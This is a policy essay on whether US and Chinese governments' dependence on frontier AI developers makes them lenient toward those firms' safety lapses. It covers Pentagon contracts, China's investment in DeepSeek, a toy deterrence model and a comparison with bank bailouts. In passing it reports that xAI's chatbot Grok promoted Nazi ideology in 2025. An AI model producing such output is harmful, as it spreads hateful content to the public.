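# Does being a national champion protect frontier AI developers from government punishment?

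## How AI developers became national champions

A national champion is a domestic firm that a government favours because it relies on the firm for economic or strategic strength. Airbus is a classic example: France and West Germany set it up in 1970 to give Europe a plane maker that could compete with the Americans. Over the past decade, the United States and China have come to treat a few artificial intelligence companies in a similar way. Officials in both countries say they must not come second in AI. They buy these companies' products or invest public money in the companies, and they make plans that depend on the companies continuing to deliver.

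The same companies build systems that can do serious harm when their safeguards fail, so a government may have reason to punish a firm it needs.

### The terms

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Officials use "frontier" more loosely. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a May 2026 release from the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), lists eight "frontier" companies, including Oracle and Amazon Web Services, which mostly sell computing capacity and software. Such suppliers can be as hard to replace as model developers, but when a model misbehaves, another company usually built it.

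A safety lapse is a failure of a developer's safeguards, or a breach of its own safety promises, that harms or endangers others. In the summer of 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok promoted Nazi ideology, and xAI won a Pentagon contract soon afterwards (SiliconANGLE, *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments*, 2025).

A safety framework is a developer's published promise about which risks it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, lists categories of severe risk, such as help with cyberattacks, and the levels at which OpenAI says it will add protections. OpenAI has made a separate promise about customers, barring the military from using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It could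 keep that promise while breaking its safety framework.

A sanction is any cost that a public authority imposes on a firm. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices. OpenAI called the suit unfair, and the company will pay for lawyers even if it wins.

Forbearance is an authority's choice not to use a sanction it could lawfully use, as when a traffic officer stops a speeding driver and gives him only a warning. An agency with no statute to enforce is therefore not forbearing. Forbearance is also hard to identify from outside. The Pentagon could have held back xAI's contract after the Grok episode, but its announcement of the award does not address that option. The omission is equally consistent with a deliberate decision to overlook the lapse and with nobody in the contracting office having thought about it.

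### What a government can do to a firm, and what it costs the government

Sanctions differ in the burden they place on the firm and on the authority that uses them. The burden on the authority gets less attention but matters more for this subject.

| Sanction | Cost to the firm | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Warning letter or public rebuke | Embarrassment, and notice of worse to come | Almost none |
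| Investigation | Legal fees, staff time, disclosure of internal records | Staff time |
| Fine | Money | Staff time, which the fine may more than cover |
| Lawsuit and court order | Legal fees, then whatever changes the court requires | Lawyers, and the risk of losing in public |
| Lost or refused contract | Revenue and prestige | The product, until a replacement works |
| Supply chain risk designation, a formal US finding that a supplier endangers government systems | All the contracts that the finding covers | The product, and the labour of stripping it out of existing systems |
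| Blocked or delayed release | Sales, and ground lost to rivals | Its own access to the new model |

Letters, investigations, ordinary fines and lawsuits cost a government little beyond the time of its staff, however much it needs the firm. Cancelling a contract, designating a supplier or blocking a release takes something away from the government too. How much it takes away depends on the government's dependence: how much it would lose, and for how long, if it stopped using that supplier. So if reliance does protect AI developers, the protection should show up mainly as contracts that nobody cancels and releases that nobody blocks. Missing fines would be weaker evidence, since an official who needs a firm's product can fine the firm on Monday and go on using the product on Tuesday. (A fine large enough to cripple the firm is another matter, as is a fine on a firm in which the government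 owns shares.)

The US government already has rules for cutting off an AI supplier that breaks its contract. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write requirements on political bias into their contracts for language models, so that they could terminate for default if a vendor refused to correct a violation. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon issued templates for enforcing these requirements. The budget office exempted national security systems, however, and the example shows only that officials know how to attach a penalty to an AI contract when they care about the subject.

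### The race with China

Race framing describes AI policy as a contest with a rival country in which the main danger is losing time. The American version dates from 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that US defence and technology circles took notice at once. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ranked the contest as equal to or greater than the space race.

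Technology companies soon began to use the idea. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before the US Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He said that Chinese technology companies were a real strategic threat, and that if the United States restricted American work in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". His company was in trouble for failing to protect the public, and he pointed to China, an early example of the argument central to the rest of the debate. However, he was arguing against future restrictions, which is not quite the same as asking to escape a penalty for what had already happened.

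The framing then began to shape budgets. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, called for the Pentagon to increase its AI spending fivefold and build closer ties with commercial AI providers. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, argues that the race with China has made AI companies "too strategically important" to fail. It lists bills that the industry has opposed by citing the race: a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a broad bill on AI accountability. The list shows that lobbyists repeatedly invoked China to resist regulation, but not that the argument changed votes, since each bill had many other opponents. Transformer's account has the same limit, and its writer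 grants that some who talk of a race sincerely believe in it.

The race has not always worked in the companies' favour. The Biden administration took it as a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips from October 2022. According to AI Now, later rules left Nvidia, the leading chip maker, and Oracle deeply unhappy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was among those asking for tighter controls. Officials who believe in a race will evidently impose heavy costs on a domestic firm when they think the race requires it.

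The idea of an AI race became the stated basis of policy under President Trump. In January 2025, soon after taking office, he rescinded Biden's order requiring basic safety reports from AI companies. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", which opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and calls for cutting red tape. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, an essay that disputes the idea, collects similar statements from both parties. The Republican senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to "saddle" developers with European-style rules. The Democratic leader Chuck Schumer warned that a country behind on AI would fall behind everywhere. The most relevant statement is from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, whose department buys the models. He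 ordered the military to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it, so the order tells the military to tolerate some safety failures.

By September 2026 some of the industry's leaders had changed their position. Amodei called for slowing the pace at which companies improve their models, and Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed him. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, responded that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" and said the department wanted to harness the American laboratories' commercial dominance. Companies may have helped persuade Washington that it was in an AI race, but officials now hold that view even as some company leaders call for slowing down.

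### What the Pentagon came to rely on

The contracts began small by military standards. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The contracts have a two-year term (Bowden, 2025). Even if the Pentagon spent the maximum, the four together would come to $400 million a year, less than a quarter of the AI budget it had asked for in 2024.

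The companies work more closely with the Pentagon than the sums involved suggest. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept, a news site, obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and those prototypes became the basis of the tools that now run on the Pentagon's classified networks. All four agreements also provide for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other. A firm that works with its customer in this way is harder to replace than one that delivers a finished program, because when it leaves, it takes some of what it has learned about the customer with it.

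Two kinds of use followed, the first open to nearly everyone in the department. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models for office work, starting with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026, both cleared for sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Claude was due to join until Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on military use.

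Use of generative AI in the department has grown very fast. About 80,000 people there used it at the start of Trump's second term. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, as saying that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil by late September 2026, and that about half a million used it almost every day. A day later, Stanley gave a higher figure of up to 2 million people a week. Both figures cannot be right, because the number of weekly users cannot exceed the number of people who have ever logged on. Mazol's is safer because he gave a breakdown.

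User counts are a poor measure of how much the department depends on GenAI.mil, because much of what people do there is paperwork that can wait. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home, as the government portal lacked much of what made the commercial version useful. If the department lost GenAI.mil, many users would be annoyed, but most would manage without it.

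On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their technology on its classified networks. The stated purposes include helping commanders make decisions in complex operations. In its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), the Office of Senator Warren complains that the public knows little about these uses, and notes that SpaceX now includes xAI. Mazol says that frontier models will spread through the secret and top secret networks and into the most restricted programmes.

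In Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), Emil Michael, the undersecretary in charge of research and engineering, calls it a mistake that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model", which was Anthropic's. Replacing it took the department most of a year. About six months after the formal break, Michael said 90% of the classified work had been moved. He has every reason to make the move sound easy, so it was probably at least as hard as that figure suggests. His remedy is to have several suppliers at once, which makes it easier to drop any one developer but leaves the department just as reliant on the small group they all come from.

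The government also relies on Anthropic outside the Pentagon. About 500 federal, state and local government organisations use Claude, according to an unverified company count in Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026), and an October 2026 purchasing agreement gives agencies a 40% discount on usage. People have also moved between government and AI developers. OpenAI's lead for national security strategic initiatives, Caroline Zier, is a former deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary, and in November 2026 the company hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, to advise on national security, according to Business Standard's *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role*.

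### China's money

The Chinese state has a more direct financial stake in its developers. Leia Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, dates Beijing's active promotion of the industry to 2017, when it designated AI a strategic technology. More recently, the government has set up national AI funds and committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures, with an emphasis on young companies.

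DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, refused outside investment for years, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it from his hedge fund. That changed in 2026, when it needed more computing power. The company announced nothing, and some of the first public evidence came from a luggage maker, Anhui Korrun, which had put money into a fund that bought a small stake in DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* used Korrun's stock exchange filing to calculate that 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek implies a valuation of about 351 billion yuan (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors in a round that October.

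This makes DeepSeek a national champion by the definition above, because Beijing is counting on the firm for strategic strength, but the label is disputed. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who studies Chinese regulation, wrote in The Wire China, before the state's investment was settled, that it would be naive to see DeepSeek that way. In her account, the national AI fund, which started with 60 billion yuan, is building a whole supply chain and wants DeepSeek's models to run well on Chinese chips. Her distinction matters because a government that backs a whole field can let individual firms fail. By Wang's figures, roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years.

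Zhang also warns that, in both countries, a government that owns part of an AI developer may hesitate to intervene aggressively, including on safety. The Trump administration has reportedly discussed taking shares in OpenAI and other American developers. Owning shares would give a government a reason to be lenient even with fines, the sanction that otherwise harms its own interests least.

The two governments need these firms, and officials have said so in public. That reliance could lead a government to overlook a firm's safety failures, but it could also lead the government to insist that they be fixed. The test is whether a government punishes a national champion less than it would punish another firm for the same safety failure, because a light penalty on its own may only reflect a minor offence or a weak law.

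## The case that dependence protects developers

If an AI developer breaks its own safety promises while an army is using its models to plan supply routes, cancelling the contract would hurt the army as well as the developer. If officials can see this, so can the developer, which may then take risks that a less useful company would avoid. The argument that dependence protects developers can hold even if officials are honest and dislike the company, as long as they consider the harm that punishment would do to their own side.

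### Where the claim comes from

Much of the groundwork for this case comes from critics of how governments talk about the race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes what Abiri calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that in a race for the most advanced AI, each extra month of speed does more for a country's security than near-term oversight could. A government that holds this belief puts off regulation until its own developers have an unassailable lead.

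Abiri disputes all three assumptions the doctrine depends on: that a burst of speed produces a lead rivals cannot quickly close, that safety rules slow developers down enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first adds more to a country's security than hasty deployment takes away.

His evidence on the lead comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. His evidence on the drag from rules includes the British financial regulator's testing scheme for new products, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. He also admits that bad rules slow an industry down. His evidence on drag is weaker for AI, since most of it comes from finance,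 cars and medicines.

Abiri thinks the doctrine survives because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. He finds a narrower version in Beijing, where regulators dropped blanket licensing from their final 2023 rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and content controls.

Whether the doctrine is mistaken matters little to who gets punished, because an official who believes that every month is precious will hesitate just as long even if that belief is wrong.

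Abiri writes about rules, however, and the argument does not automatically extend to penalties. A safety rule slows every developer, whereas a penalty falls on one while its domestic rivals carry on. An official could therefore oppose AI regulation and still be willing to punish a particular company, trusting the others to keep the country ahead. The Regulation Sacrifice gives officials a reason for leniency mainly when the offender is well ahead of its domestic rivals, or when the sanction would slow the whole industry.

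The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (2025) makes the financial argument. It compares public support for AI to the bailouts of the banks and car makers, but describes AI as more speculative and its value to the public as unproven. It notes that seven technology companies make up more than 30% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms. If AI disappoints, people who have never used a chatbot will lose savings. A finance ministry can therefore depend on an AI developer without buying its models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not among the seven, so this kind of dependence applies to them only indirectly, through the chips and data centres they pay for.

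In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Vanderbilt law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and former White House official Alex Pascal argue that a government that relies on a few AI champions gives those firms power over it. A sole supplier can charge more, demand concessions and operate in private markets "with relative impunity", because the government has no alternative. They add that for decades the Pentagon has kept making deals with the same contractors even when systems were late, over budget or did not work. This complaint covers aircraft makers such as Boeing as well as software firms.

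That is as close as any of these writers comes to saying that dependence blocks punishment, but it is a general remark about contractors, and they cite no AI case to support it. Their main example of a firm with too much power is Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine. It shows the danger of a supplier refusing to serve, but it doesn't show a government refusing to punish. When Sitaraman and Pascal call AI champions "unregulated", they mean free of rules on market structure, and they accept that ordinary American law applies.

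### How reliance could hold officials back

Dependence could hold officials back in three ways, and the most direct is that punishing a developer could mean losing its product. The harm depends on how people use the model. An office worker who loses a chatbot can write her own memos for a while, but an intelligence analyst who has built his whole method around one model may have to start again. The supplier can also use the loss as a threat, though this works only if losing the company would hurt the government. Sitaraman and Pascal warn that a contractor's leaders might withhold a critical product over a political disagreement, and the AI Now Institute reports that OpenAI has threatened to relocate if Washington does not give it enough support.

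Race framing makes that loss more serious. Six months on a worse model would otherwise be an inconvenience, but a rival gains ground in that time. Sitaraman and Pascal quote James Andrew Lewis, a security analyst at CSIS, who wrote in 2022 that breaking up large technology firms was not an experiment to try in the middle of a growing conflict with China. Since a break-up is a sanction, Lewis was directly making the national champion argument.

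People who agree that the American lead in AI is small draw opposite conclusions from it. OpenAI (2025) told the White House that the lead "is not wide and is narrowing", and gave this as a reason to remove obstacles in its way. Abiri concludes from the same shrinking gap that a lead of a few months does not justify any sacrifice of safety. Officials are probably more likely to reason as OpenAI does, because a regulator who holds back an American laboratory will be blamed if a Chinese one overtakes it soon afterwards. Hardly anyone will blame an official for not imposing a penalty, at least until another accident happens.

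The same officials also buy from the firm and judge it. The Pentagon's AI office gave xAI a contract soon after Grok had promoted Nazi ideology, and the staff who would have had to object also wanted the product. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force on AI announced in October 2026, so one of the government's heavier users of information technology can also judge its suppliers. Some officials have also worked in the industry. The AI Now Institute lists Michael Kratsios of Scale AI, who became the president's science and technology director, and Jacob Helberg of Palantir, whom Trump chose for a senior economic post. Climate and Community, an advocacy group, argues that government buying, weak antitrust enforcement and the movement of people from industry into government have together produced a sense that AI is "too strategic to fail".

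But a government that buys a model knows it well and has its own reasons to want it safe, so it may spot a failure sooner than an outside regulator and react more angrily. Its reaction depends largely on who is harmed. Grok's outburst offended the public but did not affect the Pentagon's logistics. A model that leaked war plans would surely bring a faster response from the officials who had bought it. If being both buyer and judge makes a government lenient, it should do so mainly for failures that harm outsiders.

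### A small model of deterrence

Some simple arithmetic makes the argument easier to test. An official punishes a developer when the benefit, B, is greater than the cost, C. The benefit covers whatever the official values about punishing: discouraging the next lapse, upholding the law, satisfying an angry public. The cost is what the government loses each month without the supplier, multiplied by the months it needs to find a replacement:

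C = monthly loss × months to replace the supplier

The developer does its own sums. Cutting safety work saves it money, and it compares that saving with the penalty it can expect. The threat of punishment deters it when:

chance of detection × chance that the official acts × size of the sanction > saving from cutting safety

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer saves $200 million by cutting safety work, the government has a 0.5 chance of finding out, and the sanction would cost the developer $1,000 million. The expected penalty is then $500 million multiplied by the chance that the official acts. This exceeds the $200 million saving only if that chance is above 0.4. Below 0.4, the sanction does not deter the developer, even though it is five times the saving.

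Suppose B, the benefit of punishing the developer, is $500 million, and the government loses $100 million for each month without the supplier. The official would then punish only if a replacement took less than five months. Punishing would cost $300 million if a replacement took three months, so the official would go ahead, but a 12-month replacement would raise the cost to $1.2 billion and the official would hold back. Race framing can be represented as a higher monthly loss, and doubling that loss would lower the break-even point to two and a half months.

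| Months to replace the supplier | Cost of punishing at $100m a month | Cost of punishing at $200m a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $200m: official punishes | $400m: official punishes |
| 3 | $300m: official punishes | $600m: official holds back |
| 12 | $1,200m: official holds back | $2,400m: official holds back |

*Invented figures, with a benefit from punishing of $500m.*

The two calculations are linked by the developer's guess about how long replacement would take. If everyone knew that it would take 12 months, the chance of government action would be zero, but usually nobody knows. A developer that sees a 30% chance that the government could replace it within five months faces an expected penalty of $150 million and cuts safety. If it puts that chance at 50%, the expected penalty is $250 million and it doesn't cut safety. A government can therefore improve a developer's behaviour without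 punishing anyone, by making it believable that a substitute is nearly ready.

The model also applies to an official whose department buys the product. The department bears the whole cost of losing it, but many of the people the punishment would protect are outside the department. If the official counts only $200 million of the $500 million benefit, even the three-month replacement is too expensive. A regulator that never uses the product bears little cost beyond its lawyers' time, so it will punish for a much smaller benefit.

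Reliance can also lower the chance of detection. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that a government that contracts out its technical work loses the staff who could evaluate what the contractors sell it. Even if the official always acted, cutting the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.2 would reduce the expected penalty to $200 million, the same as the saving.

The biggest weakness of the model is that C applies only to sanctions that interrupt supply, so it gives an official no reason to hold back a fine. For the argument to cover fines, either the law must not allow one as large as $1,000 million, or officials must fear that it would weaken the champion. The legal limit may matter more than people who worry about dependence admit. If the largest possible fine were $50 million, the expected penalty would be $25 million even with a tireless official. That is an eighth of what the developer saves,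 so the developer could still feel safe.

An official can also reduce C by giving notice. If the government announces that a ban on a supplier will start in a year, it can keep using the product while it looks for another, and may avoid the monthly loss entirely. But the delay also gives the developer a year to lobby against the ban, and the officials who granted it may have left office by the time the ban starts.

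B could also be larger than an official's first estimate. An official who expects to deal with the same companies for 20 years has good reason to punish an early lapse even at a heavy loss, because the reputation will be useful later. Political appointees rarely expect to stay that long, so this describes career regulators better than the people who run the Pentagon.

### The parallel with banks

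Governments have faced this problem before in banking. Before a crisis, a government wants banks to believe it will let them fail, so that they stay careful. Once a crisis arrives, letting them fail would wreck the economy, so the government rescues them. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent because the best plan to announce in advance is no longer the best plan to carry out. Banks know this, so the announcement does not make them careful.

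Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, describe a problem that does not depend on any one bank's size, unlike the better-known problem of banks that are "too big to fail". In their model, banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so they are in trouble when they can no longer get short-term loans. When all the banks do this, the authorities "have little choice but intervening". Each bank then profits from taking the risk because the others are taking it too, so banks deliberately take the same risks at the same time.

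The same problem could weaken the Pentagon's strategy of signing up several suppliers to avoid relying on one AI model. That strategy works if one supplier fails and the rest do not. But if all of them have cut the same corner, such as skipping a slow test before release, replacing one offender means hiring another. The replacement time in the model then becomes the time it takes to repair the whole industry. The developers could all cut the same corner without conspiring, because a company that keeps running the slow test falls behind rivals that skip it.

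Farhi and Tirole also find that a rescue becomes more attractive as banks borrow more, because its benefit grows with their borrowing while its harm is largely fixed. Something similar could happen as governments use more AI. The monthly loss from dropping a supplier rises with every new user, while the benefit of punishing any given lapse may barely change. In the invented figures, a rise in the monthly loss from $100 million to $250 million would cut the break-even replacement time from five months to two. A government that could have punished a lapse in its first year as a developer's customer might not manage to punish the same lapse in its third, even if its officials were no more timid.

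An official's advance promise to be tough is therefore weak evidence of what the government will do. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht recalls that there was briefly talk of a government "backstop" for OpenAI if its finances faltered. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout, and Sam Altman played the idea down. Sacks may well have meant it, but a government that would rescue OpenAI in an emergency would also have good reason to deny it beforehand, so his denial does not show whether it would. Leicht thinks developers still have an interest in exploiting the prospect of being too big to fail.

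The comparison with banks fails in two ways. A rescue costs public money, so newspapers report it and voters resent it, whereas a decision not to impose a penalty goes almost unnoticed. That should make leniency towards a developer easier than a bailout. But a failing bank can collapse over a weekend, while a developer can pay a large penalty and keep operating. Officials dealing with an AI developer seldom face the all-or-nothing choice that forces a bank rescue, so they have less excuse for leniency.

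Farhi and Tirole propose acting before the crisis, through supervision and a rule that banks must hold a minimum of assets they can quickly turn into cash. The nearest equivalent for AI is a substitute that already works. Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to build one, with its own data centres, models and technical staff. Even a public model somewhat worse than the best commercial ones would reduce the monthly loss and shorten the wait. Sitaraman and Pascal complain that existing federal schemes fall short. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives researchers access to computing power, relies on contributions from the same large companies.

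### How developers have used the argument

Developers have asked Washington for protection from rules and liability, citing China as the reason. The notes that Mark Zuckerberg took to his 2018 Senate hearing included a similar argument against a sanction. According to Abiri, they described American technology companies as a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

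OpenAI gave the fullest version of this argument on 13 March 2025, in a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting ideas for the AI Action Plan. It proposed that AI developers voluntarily share what they learned with the federal government and give it access to their systems, in exchange for relief from the 781 AI-related bills that, by OpenAI's count, state legislators had already introduced that year. Participating companies would also receive liability protections, including federal preemption, meaning that federal law would override state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI named a California bill, SB 1047, as an example of such rules.

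OpenAI argued against state laws by saying they would give Chinese developers an advantage, because a state can enforce its laws more easily against an American company than against a Chinese one. It said the resulting burden could "undermine our national security".

Under OpenAI's scheme, a single office in the Commerce Department would be the industry's "front door" to the federal government. It would keep informed about AI risks, help set standards for testing frontier models and pass classified intelligence about threats to the companies. It would also reward companies for taking part by creating "glide paths" to government contracts, including national security work. The same office would therefore hear about a developer's risks and help that developer become a government supplier. OpenAI also urged the government to adopt frontier AI at the pace of the private sector. If the government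 accepted these proposals, it would need the companies more, while the states would be less able to hold them liable.

Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, saw "no small degree of chutzpah" in the offer of contracts as a reward, and recalled that Altman had once begged for regulation. OpenAI's complaint was still reasonable, because the state bills overlapped and a company that must comply with dozens of slightly different laws spends money on lawyers without improving safety. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* described the proposal as bold but unsurprising, given that the White House had asked for ways to lift burdens on industry. OpenAI also wrote that developers should follow clear technical standards and be accountable when they do not, and acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress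 could grant preemption. It did not ask anyone to overlook past lapses. Still, OpenAI wanted to limit state liability, which is one of the few threats to a developer that does not depend on a federal customer's goodwill.

Its competitors also used the race as an argument. According to Abiri, Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, arguing that a unified framework would protect national security. Anthropic told the White House that American developers might have to move abroad if the country did not meet their energy needs. Anthropic and OpenAI called for closer work with the government on security, and Anthropic wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly. In terms of the model, granting that request would raise the chance of detection, so it is hard to read as a plea for protection.

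The argument had some success in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the moratorium warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China, but the moratorium did not become law. This is evidence about how Congress makes rules, though, and not direct evidence of whether an agency with the power to punish a developer would use it.

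### Four predictions

If dependence protects developers, it should leave marks that an observer can find in the record.

1. **Authorities that depend on a firm choose sanctions that leave supply intact.** In practice that means letters, investigations and ordinary fines. An official who cuts off a supplier overnight, with no substitute ready, would count against the prediction. Mild penalties prove little by themselves, so the useful comparison is with how the same authority treats a supplier that it could easily do without.

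2. **Authorities that do not depend on the firm punish harder.** State attorneys general and foreign regulators do not lose a military system when they go after a developer, so for the same lapse they should go further than the Pentagon does. The comparison is fair only between authorities with similar legal powers. A European regulator may act more severely simply because it has a stricter law, and a state attorney general may do so because he belongs to the other party. Independence is also a matter of degree, as a governor whose budget relies on taxes from technology companies has something to lose as well.

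3. **Firms with ready substitutes are punished sooner.** The thing to measure is the time between the public learning of a lapse and the first sanction that costs the firm business. It should shrink as the government signs up more suppliers, except where all the suppliers share the fault. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is awkward for this prediction, because the department was then relying on Anthropic alone for its classified work. But the quarrel was about limits on military use rather than a safety lapse, so it tests how far dependence restrains an angry customer more than how it affects the policing of safety.

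4. **Bans carve out critical uses.** Return to the 12-month replacement that cost $1,200 million, and suppose that critical uses account for $80 million of the $100 million monthly loss. An official who exempts them cuts the cost of the ban to $240 million, well below the $500 million benefit, and can go ahead.

Such an exemption would not mean that the developer had escaped punishment. Suppose it reduces the sanction from $1,000 million to $600 million. If the chance of detection is 0.5 and the official is certain to act, the expected penalty is $300 million, which still exceeds the $200 million saving. The partial ban therefore deters the developer, while the threat of a full ban does not, because the official would never have imposed one. A carve-out is good evidence that dependence shaped the penalty, but to show that dependence weakened it, one would also need to know how much business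 the exemption saved the firm.

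## Three rival views: state control, thin law and deliberate restraint

If the Pentagon keeps buying from a developer that has broken its safety promises, the reason may be that it cannot do without the product. There may also be no legal ground for punishing the company, or officials may believe a penalty would harm the country more than the broken promises did. Some observers doubt that a national champion should expect mild treatment, because they think a government that relies on a company will try to take control of it.

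### State control

On the state control view, the more a country's security depends on a company, the more reason its government has to control that company. For example, a government can't ignore the opinions of a firm whose software finds weaknesses in computer systems, because an enemy with the same software could use it against the government. This view also holds that officials punish a powerful company partly to establish who is in charge.

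Dan Wang and Julian Gewirtz, who both write about China, argue in a 2026 essay that Washington and Beijing have not decided whether their AI developers are "national champions or national security threats". Their main comparison is with Jack Ma, the co-founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. After he publicly rebuked China's regulators in 2020, the authorities cancelled the stock market listing of Ant Group, the finance company linked to Alibaba, and then cracked down on much of the technology sector, despite Alibaba's importance to the Chinese economy.

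Wang and Gewirtz see the United States coming close to its own Jack Ma moment with Anthropic. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after it objected to the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In June an export control directive led Anthropic to switch off its new model, Fable 5. Washington had spent the previous decade using export controls to cripple Chinese technology champions. Officials also reportedly asked OpenAI to limit who could use its next model, so the pressure extended beyond Anthropic, which had quarrelled with them.

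Beijing has supervised its developers for longer. According to Wang and Gewirtz, it requires security assessments, tests whether models respect its political sensitivities, restricts foreign travel by some AI researchers, and ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up. To help domestic chip makers, it also stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips. That ban is hard to reconcile with the idea that a government shelters the AI developers it needs, because it deprived those developers of what they most need to keep up. But Beijing was favouring one set of champions, the chip makers, over another.

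Competition among developers makes this kind of control easier. In the invented figures used earlier, a 12-month replacement cost the government $1.2 billion. If a rival's model already runs on the same classified network, the switch might take one month and cost $100 million. At that price, an official could punish a supplier for something quite minor. The supplier's best threat, to walk away, is also weaker when three other companies want the work. Those companies will have seen the penalty, so punishing one supplier can discipline all of them.

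The government's power as a customer is limited, though. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 as the biggest in history, and a company of that size can do without a Pentagon contract worth at most $200 million over two years. The stronger measures in Wang and Gewirtz's account rely on the government's sovereign power, such as a directive restricting who may use a model, which can hurt even a company that has never sold the government anything.

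The Pentagon would also have less leverage if its suppliers acted together. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the six companies behind the White House Accord promised to "meet regularly to establish standards". If they also agreed on what they would refuse to do for the military, the Pentagon would again face something close to a single supplier.

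In the previous section's model of the dependence view, a government's reliance on a company raises C, the cost of punishing it. Wang and Gewirtz's argument implies that reliance also raises B, the benefit, because a state gains more from bringing a powerful company into line than from disciplining a weak one. Reliance then leads to mercy or severity depending on which rises more, and that may vary with the offence. B is large when a company defies the government, but when a chatbot insults strangers, B is about the same whether or not the government needs the company. A government could therefore forgive a champion's safety lapse and, in the same year, punish it severely for disobedience.

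If so, state control would not necessarily make developers safer, and it might lead them to disclose less. Wang and Gewirtz tell the heads of AI companies to stop "doom trolling", by which they mean making panicked claims about AI's destructive potential without a plan to work with the government on it. Amodei had said publicly that companies using Anthropic's Mythos model called it a "superweapon", and reports of what Mythos could do appear to have shocked the administration. Another developer might conclude that Anthropic would have been better off saying less. Governments learn much of what they know about these models from the companies, so they would be less likely to detect a lapse if companies disclosed less.

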